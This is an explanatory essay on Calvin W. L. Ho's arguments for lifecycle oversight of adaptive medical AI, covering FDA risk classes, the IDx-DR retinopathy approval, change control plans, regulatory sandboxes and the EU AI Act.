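# Calvin W. L. Ho on regulatory sandboxes and adaptive regulation of health AI

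## Why one-time approval does not fit medical software that learns

Calvin W. L. Ho is a health lawyer who writes about how governments should oversee artificial intelligence in medicine. He practised law in London and Singapore, and taught biomedical ethics at the National University of Singapore and then law at the University of Hong Kong. According to Monash University, he is now an associate professor at its law school in Australia.

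Before a company can sell a medical device of any real risk in the United States, the European Union or China, it must produce evidence that the device is safe and works. Most of the scrutiny happens at that point. This approach, called point-in-time approval, is based on the assumption that the device's risks will stay much the same afterwards. Ho (2023), in *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance*, argues that this assumption fails for software that keeps learning, because it can drift from the version the regulator examined. He wants oversight to continue while a device is in use, with patients and clinicians taking part. He suggests that one form of this oversight could be the regulatory sandbox, a time-limited arrangement for trying a product under a regulator's supervision.

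The argument depends on the difference between locked and adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new data after release, so the same scan could get one reading in March and another in June without anyone at the company changing the code. Both kinds can be built with machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples, but a locked algorithm stops learning before the product is released. Usage of these terms varies. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use "adaptive" for models that a maker retrains in distinct stages, and "continually learning" for models that update with each new case. Under the definitions above, their staged models are locked between releases.

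Much of this software is also "software as a medical device", meaning that it serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. For example, a program on a server that analyzes photographs of the eye qualifies, but code that drives an infusion pump does not.

### How regulators sort devices by risk

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes. Class I holds low-risk products such as gauze, which have to meet only general requirements. Class II holds moderate-risk products such as sutures and diagnostic X-ray machines, which must also meet special controls for their type, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III holds products that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers. These need premarket approval, the most demanding route to market. China also has three classes. The EU has four (I, IIa, IIb and III);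 makers certify low-risk products themselves, while private firms known as notified bodies review the riskier ones.

In all three places, a device's class depends heavily on its intended use, which regulators determine from the maker's labels, advertisements and other statements. Ho observes that these schemes treat a device's risk as "quantifiable and static". They are based on the assumption that its functions stay the same and its results are predictable for the stated use.

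Software fits awkwardly into rules developed around physical harm, invasiveness and radiation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, therefore proposed a separate scheme. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) assigns software to one of four levels of impact, with IV the highest, based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role the software's output plays in care.

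| What the output does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | Level IV | Level III | Level II |
| Drives management | Level III | Level II | Level I |
| Only informs management | Level II | Level I | Level I |

Output that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action, and IMDRF includes screening and detection in this category. Output that drives management guides the next test or treatment, for example by triaging patients or identifying early signs of disease. Output that only informs does not lead to near-term action.

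Some programs screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. The condition seems "serious" rather than "critical", since it usually advances slowly but timely treatment can prevent irreversible loss. Such a program belongs at level III if its result counts as detection, or at level II if it counts as triage because an eye specialist makes the definitive diagnosis. Ho reproduces the matrix without assigning such a tool a level. IMDRF's wording allows both readings, though level III seems to fit better for a tool whose result no clinician has to interpret. The choice has no legal effect, because IMDRF offers the matrix as a shared vocabulary and not as a regulatory classification.

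Ho points out that the software's technical characteristics do not affect its level. It follows, though he does not put it this way, that a locked screening program and one that retrains itself every night get the same level if their makers describe them in the same terms. A maker has to reconsider the level when a change alters the product's formal description, but learning can change a program's accuracy without changing that description. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) partly addresses this problem by adding change management to what a maker should describe. It supplements the 2014 matrix and leaves the four levels unchanged.

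### IDx-DR

Ho discusses IDx-DR, a system that detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes, in several papers. When FDA authorised it in April 2018, it became the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that FDA allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a commercial copy of FDA's decision summary, describes how the system works. A fundus camera, which photographs the back of the eye, connects to a computer in the clinic. Staff use client software on that computer to choose two images of each eye and send them over the internet to IDx-Service, a program on a secure server. Analysis software inside IDx-Service checks the images' quality and looks for disease. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient is screened again in twelve months.

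Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report the clinical evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Between January and July 2017, they enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures for the software after four hours' training. Specialist photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's result. Of the 819 participants with usable results from both the software and the readers, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them.

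The trial had deliberately recruited extra people with high blood sugar so as to find enough cases. Its primary estimates came from a statistical model, with a correction for that recruitment in the case of specificity:

- Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flagged, was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2), against a target of 85%.
- Specificity, the share of people without it whom the software cleared, was 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7), against a target of 82.5%.

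IDx, the maker, paid for the study, and the 819 participants exclude another 73 who completed it. Forty of those 73 had no full expert grading. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software had got all 40 wrong, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the target but still above 75%, the level the trial had to rule out. Ho's own criticism is that IDx-DR could not at that stage evaluate the most severe retinopathy. The software does not grade severity, but it did flag all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form.

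Most Class II devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already lawfully on sale. A product with no predicate falls into Class III by default, however modest its risks. IDx-DR avoided this by taking the De Novo route, which is for novel products of low to moderate risk. Ho's chapter *When Learning Is Continuous* (2021) mentions the De Novo review but later suggests, in a parenthesis, that FDA cleared IDx-DR against a predicate. His 2023 article corrects the slip, consistent with FDA's summary. The decision created a new Class II type, the "retinal diagnostic software device".

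Later products of this type can use IDx-DR as their own predicate, and Ho writes that this is usually done without generating clinical evidence. He also cites a study which found that devices cleared against a predicate with a past Class I recall were six times more likely to be recalled than similar devices. When the maker updated IDx-DR in 2021, it supplied no new clinical data and referred back to the 2018 submission, according to the FDA record that Innolitics hosts. But the special controls for this device type require clinical performance data, and companies have collected them. AEYE-DS, a similar tool listed under the same type in a 2022 record from Innolitics, has been tested in three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a paper by its makers, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026).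 *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports a new prospective study that the maker of IDx-DR ran on a successor with a handheld camera.

### Whether approval tested the learning

Ho's main inference from the IDx-DR case first appears in *Governance of automated image analysis and artificial intelligence analytics in healthcare* (Ho, Soon and colleagues, 2019). The "auto-didactic", or self-teaching, aspect of the algorithm had been locked before the trial, so the paper questions whether the trial tested the AI feature at all. *When Learning Is Continuous* repeats the doubt. By 2023, Ho was claiming outright that the FDA had approved IDx-DR as though it were a standard non-AI device, without assessing its capacity to learn.

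Abràmoff and colleagues report that an outside contractor locked the complete system before the study began and kept the company away from it until the data were final. But its makers had already trained its neural networks to recognise haemorrhages and other lesions, using more than a million patches of retinal images, and the trial measured how well the trained system worked. So the trial did test the AI, though it could not test learning after release. IDx-DR probably had no such function to switch off, since neither the trial paper's account of the algorithm nor the software description in FDA's summary mentions one. The summary refers instead to improvements the company would make itself, under a protocol stating how large a change would require a new submission. IDx-DR was locked under the definitions given earlier, but FDA's wording may have misled readers, since its definition of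 the device type includes the words "an adaptive algorithm", and Ho uses the same phrase for the product.

A narrower version of the inference still holds. FDA based its decision on the accuracy of one version of the software with one model of camera, and the trial provides no evidence about a version that had retrained itself. That is enough to support Ho's general point, but IDx-DR is an example of one-time approval applied to a fixed product, not of one-time approval failing.

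There seems to be no public record of any regulator authorising a device that keeps learning in use. Ho writes in 2023 that some AI devices can adapt through "unsupervised" learning and so depart significantly from the version that won approval, but the American evidence suggests otherwise. Citeline's *Califf Says US FDA's Role In Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Development Is 'Convener'*, a trade report from Robert Califf's time as FDA commissioner, describes the hundreds of AI products that the agency had approved as having closed algorithms that cannot change. In 2026 Burgon and colleagues still call locked models the traditional choice for clinical devices, and they name no authorised device that learns continuously. Even planned updating is rare. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, only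 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, in which FDA agrees beforehand to certain later changes. The evidence for the EU and China is much more limited, and the lack of a public record is weaker evidence than a plain statement from the regulators would be.

Ho's argument is therefore mostly about devices that regulators have not yet authorized. He could fairly reply that one-time approval is part of the reason, since makers lock their software when regulators won't accept it otherwise. He also concedes that the existing risk categories would suffice if regulators simply insisted that AI devices behave as predictably as conventional ones. He objects to that policy because patients would lose the benefits of software that improves with use, and he grounds his objection in the human right to science, the right to share in scientific progress. The objection's strength depends on how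 large those benefits are. Software that learns continuously would have to do better than locked software with frequent, tested updates, and the 2023 article gives no measurements that would settle whether it does.

### What fixed approval does well, and where it falls short

The locking of the algorithm troubles Ho, but it also made the trial result meaningful. If the algorithm had kept learning during those six months, the 87.2% figure would not have described any particular version. IDx discussed its targets with FDA beforehand and had no access to the software during the study, and the result applies to an identifiable version. FDA could also reason about the likely errors. A later screening would probably catch a missed case, because the disease progresses slowly, and a false alarm would send the patient for an unneeded eye examination.

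Ho writes that risk-based classification has suited conventional devices and will probably continue to suit them, along with the many AI devices whose uses and inherent risks do not change significantly over their lives. He says he does not propose to replace it. Kim (2026), writing in an American law review, goes much further, arguing that regulation by equivalence is fundamentally incompatible with machine learning and that FDA neglects its mandate by continuing to treat medical AI as a device. The history of retinal software supports Ho's milder position more than Kim's, because the device framework handled a locked product tolerably well and led later entrants to conduct new clinical studies.

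If anything, Ho concedes too much. Burgon and colleagues note that even a locked algorithm can lose accuracy over time because the clinic around it changes. In a simulation, they trained an image classifier on X-rays from one population and shifted the mix towards another over four steps. Performance held roughly steady when the whole model could retrain at each step, but declined when they froze everything except the final layer, which left the model little room to learn. Because this was a research model and an artificial shift, the result is weak evidence of how fast a real device would decline.

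Retraining creates a measurement problem in turn. Write S(M|D) for the performance of model M on test data D, and suppose that a maker updates both between step V−1 and step V. From the definitions that Burgon and colleagues give, it follows that the visible change in performance is the difference between two quantities:

S(M_V|D_V) − S(M_{V−1}|D_{V−1}) = learning − potential

- Learning is S(M_V|D_V) − S(M_{V−1}|D_V), the gain on the current data that comes from changing the model.
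- Potential is S(M_{V−1}|D_{V−1}) − S(M_{V−1}|D_V), the performance that the old model loses when it meets the new data.

In a worked example by Burgon and colleagues, two systems both improve from 0.6 to 0.8, one because it learned and the other only because the test got easier. To catch a model that forgets, they add a third measure, retention, which averages the new model's performance on earlier datasets and gives more weight to the recent ones. All three measures need results from more than one step, which a single examination before sale cannot supply.

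Fixed approval can also miss problems unrelated to change. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the software with ophthalmologists' examinations. For severe retinopathy, its sensitivity was 94.4% and its specificity 90.5% among patients whose images it could analyse. Both figures fell when the count included patients with missing or unreadable images, who still need an answer in an ordinary clinic.

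## Oversight across a device's whole life

Medical research and medical care usually run under separate rules. A trial has a protocol, an ethics committee and volunteers who have agreed to take part, while a clinic has patients who came for treatment. According to *When Learning Is Continuous*, a device normally goes through a pilot with 10 to 15 people, a feasibility study with 20 to 30, and a pivotal study with 100 to 300 to establish that it works. Most of the research stops once the device moves into care, although some makers follow more than 1,000 users in a post-approval study.

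Ho argues that software which keeps learning breaks this sequence. Each patient it examines may change how it examines the next, so the research that produced the device continues in the clinic. He connects this with the idea of a learning health system, which routinely turns data from care into knowledge and uses that knowledge in care. In eye screening, for example, a specialist's diagnosis of a referred patient could become a training case for the software that made the referral. Ho writes that if such a system depends on continuous monitoring of risk, it needs more robust and responsive regulation, "not less". Regulators would also have to learn, managing risk by experiment and revision instead of by applying fixed rules.

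If research continues inside the clinic, patients there may be owed the same protections as trial volunteers, including ethics review and a chance to refuse, but Ho leaves this question open. In 2023, Ho noted that most jurisdictions already protected research participants, but that safeguards for patients who contribute data from ordinary use were still incomplete.

### Ho's answer to "wait and see"

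The 2021 chapter disagrees with the legal scholar Chris Reed. In *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, Reed (2018) accepts that replacing human decisions with AI will create unforeseeable risks, but he thinks it is too early for a general system of AI regulation. In his view, existing law already assigns responsibility, and therefore liability, to persons, and it can handle most cases if makers can explain how a decision was made. An explanation given afterwards is often enough for a victim to be compensated. Requiring one in advance could rule out some technologies, such as neural networks, so Reed would do so only where AI threatens fundamental rights or society needs reassurance about safety. He wants new rules where AI clearly creates risks that current law cannot handle. Otherwise, he recommends "masterly inactivity" rather than rushing to regulate without enough knowledge.

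Ho reads this as a qualified "No" to the question of whether AI needs regulation now. His own answer is a qualified "Yes", partly because medical devices already have a regulatory framework that can be adapted. He also suspects that enthusiasm for a "light touch" often reflects a wish for national economic advantage, and that it leaves private companies to set the agenda.

The two positions are closer than the one-word answers suggest. Reed favours working within existing schemes, and Ho proposes to adapt one. Medical software also seems to fall under Reed's own exception for technology whose safety the public needs to be sure of. They disagree mainly about timing. Reed would add rules once a risk is clear, and Ho would act earlier. Ho concedes that the more serious harms are "still essentially anticipatory", which Reed could take as a reason to wait. Ho does not make the stronger reply that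 a screening program can get worse slowly across many clinics before anyone sees a pattern, and that compensating patients afterwards would not restore their sight.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

Under lifecycle regulation, regulators expect a product to change and try to control how it changes. FDA's main tool is the predetermined change control plan. The agency proposed it in a 2019 discussion paper, Congress gave it a statutory basis in 2022, and FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the final guidance stayed close to the earlier draft, and that the most noteworthy change was to the title, which now covers AI in general rather than only machine learning.

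The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. Ho's two texts describe the 2019 proposal, which had "pre-specifications" for the changes and an "Algorithm Change Protocol" for the method.

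In an invented example, a company sells a locked program that screens for diabetic retinopathy in photographs from one model of camera. The company expects clinics to start buying a cheaper handheld camera.

1. **Describe the change.** In its first application to FDA, the company states that it may retrain the model to read images from the handheld camera. The intended use, the type of patient and the two possible results (refer or rescreen) will stay the same.
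2. **Fix the method.** The company will keep everyone whose images it uses for training out of the test. It will freeze the new model and then test it on 400 people who have the disease and a further group who do not. It may release the model only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 85%, and it sets a similar floor for specificity.
3. **Assess the impact.** Retraining for the new camera might spoil results on the old one. The company therefore commits to running the test on both and to keeping the previous version ready to restore.
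4. **Get approval.** FDA reviews the plan along with the device and authorises them together.
5. **Make the change.** A year later the retrained model flags 364 of the 400 people with the disease on the new camera, a sensitivity of 91%. The interval starts at about 88%. The model passes its other tests too, so the company adds the new camera to the label and releases the update without another application.

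Suppose instead that the model had flagged 348 of the 400. Its sensitivity would be 87%, but the interval would start at about 83%, so the company could not release the model under the plan. Looking for glaucoma as well would be a new intended use, so the company would need a new review however good the results were.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. The guidance is not binding and covers all three routes to market: 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a change to a device with premarket approval generally requires a supplementary application, but a change consistent with the plan does not, provided the device remains safe and effective. A plan also includes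 requirements for performance and for labelling or notification.

Companies have updated devices in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports an update to Fibresolve, a program for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. FDA had authorised the plan for the update along with the original device. The developers retrained the locked model, made sure no patient appeared in both the training and test data, and held the new version to the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. They also had to show that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

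Fibresolve and the invented program are both locked between releases. A plan of this kind authorises a series of fixed versions, whereas Ho has in mind software that adjusts itself in real time. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

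### How often makers use the plans

Most makers of AI devices do not use a plan. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Innolitics counts 30 among 295 clearances in 2025, or 10%. The research letter that RAPS reports on, which covers 2023 to 2025, calls the low use a "missed opportunity" to improve device performance.

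Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are unsure how to put the plans into practice and that the rules are new. Nearly all the devices in their sample came before the final guidance, so their figure is not a good measure of the guidance's effect. But if Innolitics is right, the share was no higher in the first full year after the guidance.

The design of the plans may be part of the explanation. A 510(k) clearance took a median of 151 days in 2024, so a plan could save a maker about five months for each submission it avoids. A plan saves no time if the maker did not predict the change it later wants to make. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this problem about an EU proposal for similar plans, since makers of innovative devices often cannot anticipate their updates when they apply. Under current EU rules, an update may trigger a new conformity assessment,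 and the paper reports that makers often sell a static model as a result.

Some makers may also prefer not to update their products. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) point out in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that proposing an update can signal that the original product was deficient, which is awkward if FDA then refuses or delays the update.

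### Who the plans leave out

Ho welcomes the plans, which make manufacturers responsible for monitoring how their devices perform in real use and reporting the results to FDA. This turns oversight into a continuing exchange, but he objects that only the manufacturer and FDA take part. The principles behind the new approach, he writes, "do not currently extend to patients and healthcare providers".

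This might matter because setting the 85% floor in the invented plan means deciding how many people with the disease the program may miss. The company proposes the figure and FDA accepts it, and neither the patients nor the clinics have a say.

Regulators have given patients more information. Ho discusses unique device identifiers, codes that let people trace a device from manufacture to disposal, and the cards that EU patients receive with an implant. He thinks identifiers are a good step, but being able to trace a device doesn't give patients a say in how it changes. Anyone may comment on FDA guidance at any time, but those comments concern the general rules, not a particular company's plan. The public information is also limited. Of the 168 devices Almarie and colleagues studied, only 49 had summaries that reported both sensitivity and specificity, and 26 had summaries that reported the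 race or ethnicity of test patients.

The case for involving clinicians can also be made on practical grounds, without relying on human rights. Gerke and colleagues discuss a hypothetical from the FDA in which a company retrains software that warns staff when a patient is about to become unstable. The new version has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but gives its warning 15 minutes earlier. Staff may begin to doubt the alarms and ignore them because the emergency follows less closely, even though the change looks like an improvement. A test on stored data would not reveal this. Gerke and colleagues also cite a study of computer-aided mammography in which physicians did no better with the software, and in some ways did worse.

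In *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by looking at monitoring. Developers can write the monitoring plan, but hospitals have to capture the data and report incidents, so no single party can monitor a device alone. These arguments support a role for clinicians more strongly than one for patients, whose place in Ho's scheme depends more on a right.

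### The human right to science and regulatory networks

The human right to science appears in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Ho follows scholars who find three elements in it: the public's right to benefit and contribute, the scientist's right to do research, and the state's duty to provide an enabling environment. He concentrates on the state's duty. Among other things, the UN committee that interprets the Covenant asks governments to develop a national law on the right with public participation and legal remedies, to secure access to applications of science that are critical to health, and to train health professionals in new technologies.

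Ho infers from this that regulators must keep dangerous devices off the market and also let people benefit from devices that improve and take part in decisions about them. The argument's legal force varies by country. Most of Ho's material comes from FDA, but the United States signed the Covenant without ratifying it, so the right can guide policy there but does not bind FDA as treaty law.

Ho proposes oversight through a regulatory network, a non-hierarchical set of regulators, firms, clinicians, patients and others who share the work. This fits his broader idea of "regulatory governance", in which companies and civil society steer conduct alongside the state. He regards IMDRF as arguably such a network already, and the regulatory sandbox as another form. Members need not share values or interests, a point Ho takes from the anthropologist Annelise Riles, who studied networkers held together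 mainly by exchanging information, writing documents and organising conferences.

Another example comes from Ho's own fieldwork on a national bioethics body, which used consultation papers, public meetings and feedback sessions to involve people in debates on stem cell research and egg donation. According to *When Learning Is Continuous*, the "publics" that formed around it consisted of institutions and of individuals who often had institutional ties. The example is a model for the proposal but also a warning, because an open invitation tends to attract people who are already organised, and a patient with diabetes at a small clinic may never hear of it.

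Members of a network would draw on what Ho calls a "common fund of knowledges", which combines scientific, legal and practical understanding. He illustrates it with research by Mariana Valverde and colleagues on Megan's Law, the American statutes under which officials notify a community about a sexual offender living there. Prosecutors and judges use a three-tier risk scale to decide how widely to notify. Ho uses this example to argue that legal and scientific knowledge can combine without either turning into the other. But Valverde and colleagues observed that courts stressed the science behind the scale to present the law as objective regulation rather than punishment. Pooling knowledge can therefore give a contestable decision more authority than it deserves.

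In medicine, the fund is meant to anticipate problems. Members would build forecasts and scenarios and agree on goals with only partial knowledge of the future. In the invented example of the camera update, a nurse might foresee that the handheld camera will blur images of patients with a tremor, and patients might say how they weigh a missed diagnosis against an unnecessary trip to a specialist. Ho gives no worked example of this kind for a medical device.

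Ho means all this to supplement risk-based regulation, so device classes, premarket evidence and change control plans would stay. But he predicts that the recent reforms are unlikely to be effective without rights-based elements. He offers no comparison of regulators with and without such elements to support this prediction.

### When an update makes a device worse

A device that learns does not necessarily improve, and frequent changes make it harder to follow. Ho acknowledges this difficulty, citing Kerstin Vokinger and colleagues, who worry that pre-approved updates make it harder to understand how a device performs after approval. He suggests that the right to science could help.

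Ordinary follow-up after sale is a poor safeguard for adaptive devices. Gilbert (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, notes that it typically takes months or years to gather data on enough patients after a change, by which time the maker may have changed the model again. He therefore supports change protocols with faster data collection built in, rather than a ban on updates. Incident reports do not solve the problem either. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after sale, FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual degradation because a slow decline is not a reportable event.

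Leaving a model unchanged also has risks. Gilbert discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, a static tool used in hundreds of American hospitals, which an outside study found poor at identifying the onset of sepsis. He argues that periodic updates based on monitoring would have made it much safer. Lee and colleagues describe the same trade-off when comparing jurisdictions. The American approach concentrates risk after release if nobody detects a decline in performance, while the slower European approach may leave outdated models in use.

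Wider participation probably would not solve the detection problem. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people a year, of whom 100 have retinopathy. If an update lowers the software's sensitivity from 91% to 86%, the clinic misses five more people a year. These patients receive normal results, so neither they nor the nurses have any reason to complain. To detect the decline, specialists have to re-examine a sample of the patients whom the software cleared. A network could organise and pay for this work, and clinics would have to supply the sample. FDA has moved in this direction. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring plans for detecting shifts in data after release.

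Performance is harder to measure in devices that run on large language models. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, point out that the effect of changing the underlying model is unknown, and that long written answers need human evaluators, which makes drift hard to detect automatically. A plan that sets a single minimum sensitivity suits a program that answers "refer" or "rescreen" far better than one that drafts a clinical summary. Ho's call for more human judgement applies more strongly to devices that use these models, though he mainly had image analysis in mind.

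### Duties, decisions and remedies

Despite its limits, a change control plan sets out what the company must test, what result it needs and what happens if it doesn't get that result. Ho's network has no comparable rules. The 2021 chapter leaves the design of institutions outside its scope, and the 2023 article offers principles such as accountability, non-discrimination and empowerment. Ho also cites other scholars' frameworks and indicators for judging policy against the right to science, but he does not apply them to a device.

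The rules the network needs depend on whether it advises or decides. Suppose clinics want to return to an earlier version of a screening program, patients are divided and the maker refuses. Ho does not expect members to share values, so disagreements like this would be normal, and a non-hierarchical body has no obvious way to settle them. Because he keeps the risk-based rules, the regulator would presumably still make the final decision. Members would then only be consulted, and Ho would need to say when the regulator must consult them and whether it must give reasons for rejecting their advice. A network with binding powers would need rules on membership, voting and conflicts of interest.

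Others have proposed more specific arrangements. Gerke and colleagues consider approving software hospital by hospital, much as Britain's fertility regulator licenses individual clinics to perform certain procedures. They judge this not yet feasible and suggest smaller steps, such as periodically retraining users and reviewing how they use a device. Lee and colleagues want an agreed list of permissible software changes that specifies the evidence each type needs and the threshold for notifying the regulator.

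The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes furthest on remedies. Lee and colleagues write that it presumes a product is defective when its maker cannot show adequate documentation or diligence after sale, which eases an injured patient's burden of proof. Ho quotes the UN committee's demand for "effective remedies" but does not say whom a patient could hold responsible after a bad update, for what breach, or before which body.

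## Regulatory sandboxes, trust and accountability

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator adjusts or waives some of its rules for a limited time and observes the results. A company runs a clinical trial to gather evidence about its product, whereas a sandbox also helps the regulator learn whether its rules suit the product. In medicine, sandboxes could allow adaptive algorithms to run under supervision. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, name such algorithms among the products that existing frameworks fit badly and sandboxes might help.

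### How a sandbox runs

Suppose a company's program screens for diabetic retinopathy and retrains every night on that day's diagnoses by eye specialists. Under ordinary rules, each retraining might need a new assessment, so the company can't sell the program in this form.

The company applies to the sandbox, and the regulator asks whether the product is new, whether it could benefit patients, and whether an existing rule actually blocks it. The regulator would send a company with a locked program to the normal route.

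The two sides then agree on a plan. Six clinics will use the program for a year on 6,000 patients, about 600 of whom will have the disease. The regulator waives the assessment of each nightly retraining, but data protection law and the clinics' duty of care still apply. Specialists read every photograph and decide who needs referral, so no patient's care depends on the software alone. The company reports its results every month and any serious incident at once.

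The plan also needs a stopping condition. The clinics will see about 50 people with retinopathy each month. If the program catches 45 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether the program is getting worse. Six months of results at the same rate would narrow the interval to between 86% and 93%, but those results would come from about 180 versions of the program. The company could test each new version on a fixed set of stored photographs and restore the previous version if the score falls below a set minimum. That test is quick, but it would miss a change in the clinics' own patients, so the plan needs both the test and the monitoring of clinic results.

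At the end of the year, the regulator writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. The company can use the report when it applies for approval. The regulator has to decide whether to change the rule for everyone, perhaps by accepting nightly retraining within set limits. Freyer and colleagues stress this last step, because a sandbox covers one project for a limited time and can't authorise a technology on a large scale.

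### Proxies of trustworthiness

In 2023 Ho gave sandboxes only one sentence, describing them as a form of regulatory network. He develops the idea with Karel Caals, a regular co-author. In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024), Ho and Caals ask how the EU's general law on AI helps people rely on systems they cannot inspect themselves.

They draw on the philosopher J. Adam Carter, who treats trusting and responding to trust as two performances with a shared aim, so that the same standards apply to both. They take the term "proxies of trustworthiness" from Kate Harvey and Graeme Laurie, who write about health research. These proxies are the practical means by which researchers show that they deserve trust, such as consent, anonymisation and public engagement.

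For high-risk AI, the CE marking is a central proxy, indicating that a product conforms to EU law. A nurse who sees it does not need to study the training data, because others have assessed the product and regulators oversee the process. Ho and Caals call this a division of "epistemic labour". Ho was warier in 2023, noting that people often take the marking as a sign of quality, although it shows only that a device meets regulatory requirements. The marking is a good proxy only to the extent that those requirements cover what patients care about.

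A CE marking can't serve as a proxy for trust while a product is still in a sandbox, because the company has not finished showing that the product meets the requirements, and the requirements may also be under test. Ho and Caals argue that sandboxes therefore need proxies that can change more quickly, and that companies, regulators and others have to work these out together.

They apply the same reasoning to real-world testing, in which a company tries a system outside the laboratory before putting it on the market. They call both arrangements "special" trust domains because the Act treats them separately from its ordinary risk categories. A trust domain, a concept adapted from the philosopher E. Stewart, is a set of expectations about how someone will behave. Trust can break down when expectations differ, even if nobody has been careless. In the retinopathy example, a patient may assume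 that the program will stay the same all year, while the company is running the test because the program will change.

The article also bears on Ho's argument about adaptive algorithms. Ho and Caals accept that a fully adaptive system is inscrutable and would, in principle, never be trustworthy. But they think explainability is only one condition of trust, and that other conditions could justify giving such a system a specific task. They point to features of the Act such as human oversight and continuous risk management. They do not say how much oversight would make up for an algorithm that nobody can explain. A regulator would have to decide that before letting the retinopathy program retrain itself.

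### What participatory trust asks of each party

Ho and Caals use "participatory trust" for trust that the parties negotiate and adjust as testing goes on. It asks different things of each of them:

- The company agrees on a plan, keeps to it and reports serious incidents. In real-world testing it must also fix the problem or suspend the test, and be able to recall the system promptly.
- The regulator agrees on safeguards, gives guidance and, where appropriate, involves other agencies and civil society. It must also be willing to revise its own rules.
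- Clinics that test a system need instructions, a clear division of roles and qualified staff to oversee its use.
- Patients in real-world testing decide whether to take part. They can withdraw, and they can ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded.

Patients have the least room to negotiate. They can accept or refuse a plan written by the company and regulator but, as with a change control plan, nothing in this list gives them a say in how many missed cases are acceptable. Ho and Caals mostly describe the sandbox itself as dealings between companies and regulators, and they expect real-world testing to involve a wider range of people.

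In *Ensuring trustworthy use of artificial intelligence and big data analytics*, an earlier article on health insurance, Ho, Ali and Caals (2020) want insurers to have a more "collaborative" relationship with regulators and a more "participatory" one with the people they insure. They suggest, for example, that insured people could help decide how insurers combine their data from different sources. By that standard, the AI Act's sandboxes are much more collaborative than participatory. The programme for *Regulatory sandboxes as innovation partnerships*, a session at the European health conference EHFG in October 2026, still listed as open questions who may enter a sandbox and how civil society should oversee it.

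### How the AI Act reaches medical devices

Ho and Caals wrote before the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Act's provisions on real-world testing outside a sandbox then covered a list of sensitive uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public health services or setting the price of health insurance. They did not cover AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends them to such products but leaves other laws on testing in place, so device makers must still follow the rules on clinical investigations.

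The Act's sandboxes are open to medical devices, but they don't suspend device law. In the invented example, an AI Act sandbox could not by itself waive the assessment that device law might require after each retraining. The European Commission proposed separate sandboxes under device law in December 2025, and the proposal was still under negotiation in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues note that the proposal doesn't specify how the two kinds of sandbox would work together.

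Under the AI Act, a system that continues to learn after release does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider set out in the original one, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This provision resembles a predetermined change control plan and has the same weakness.

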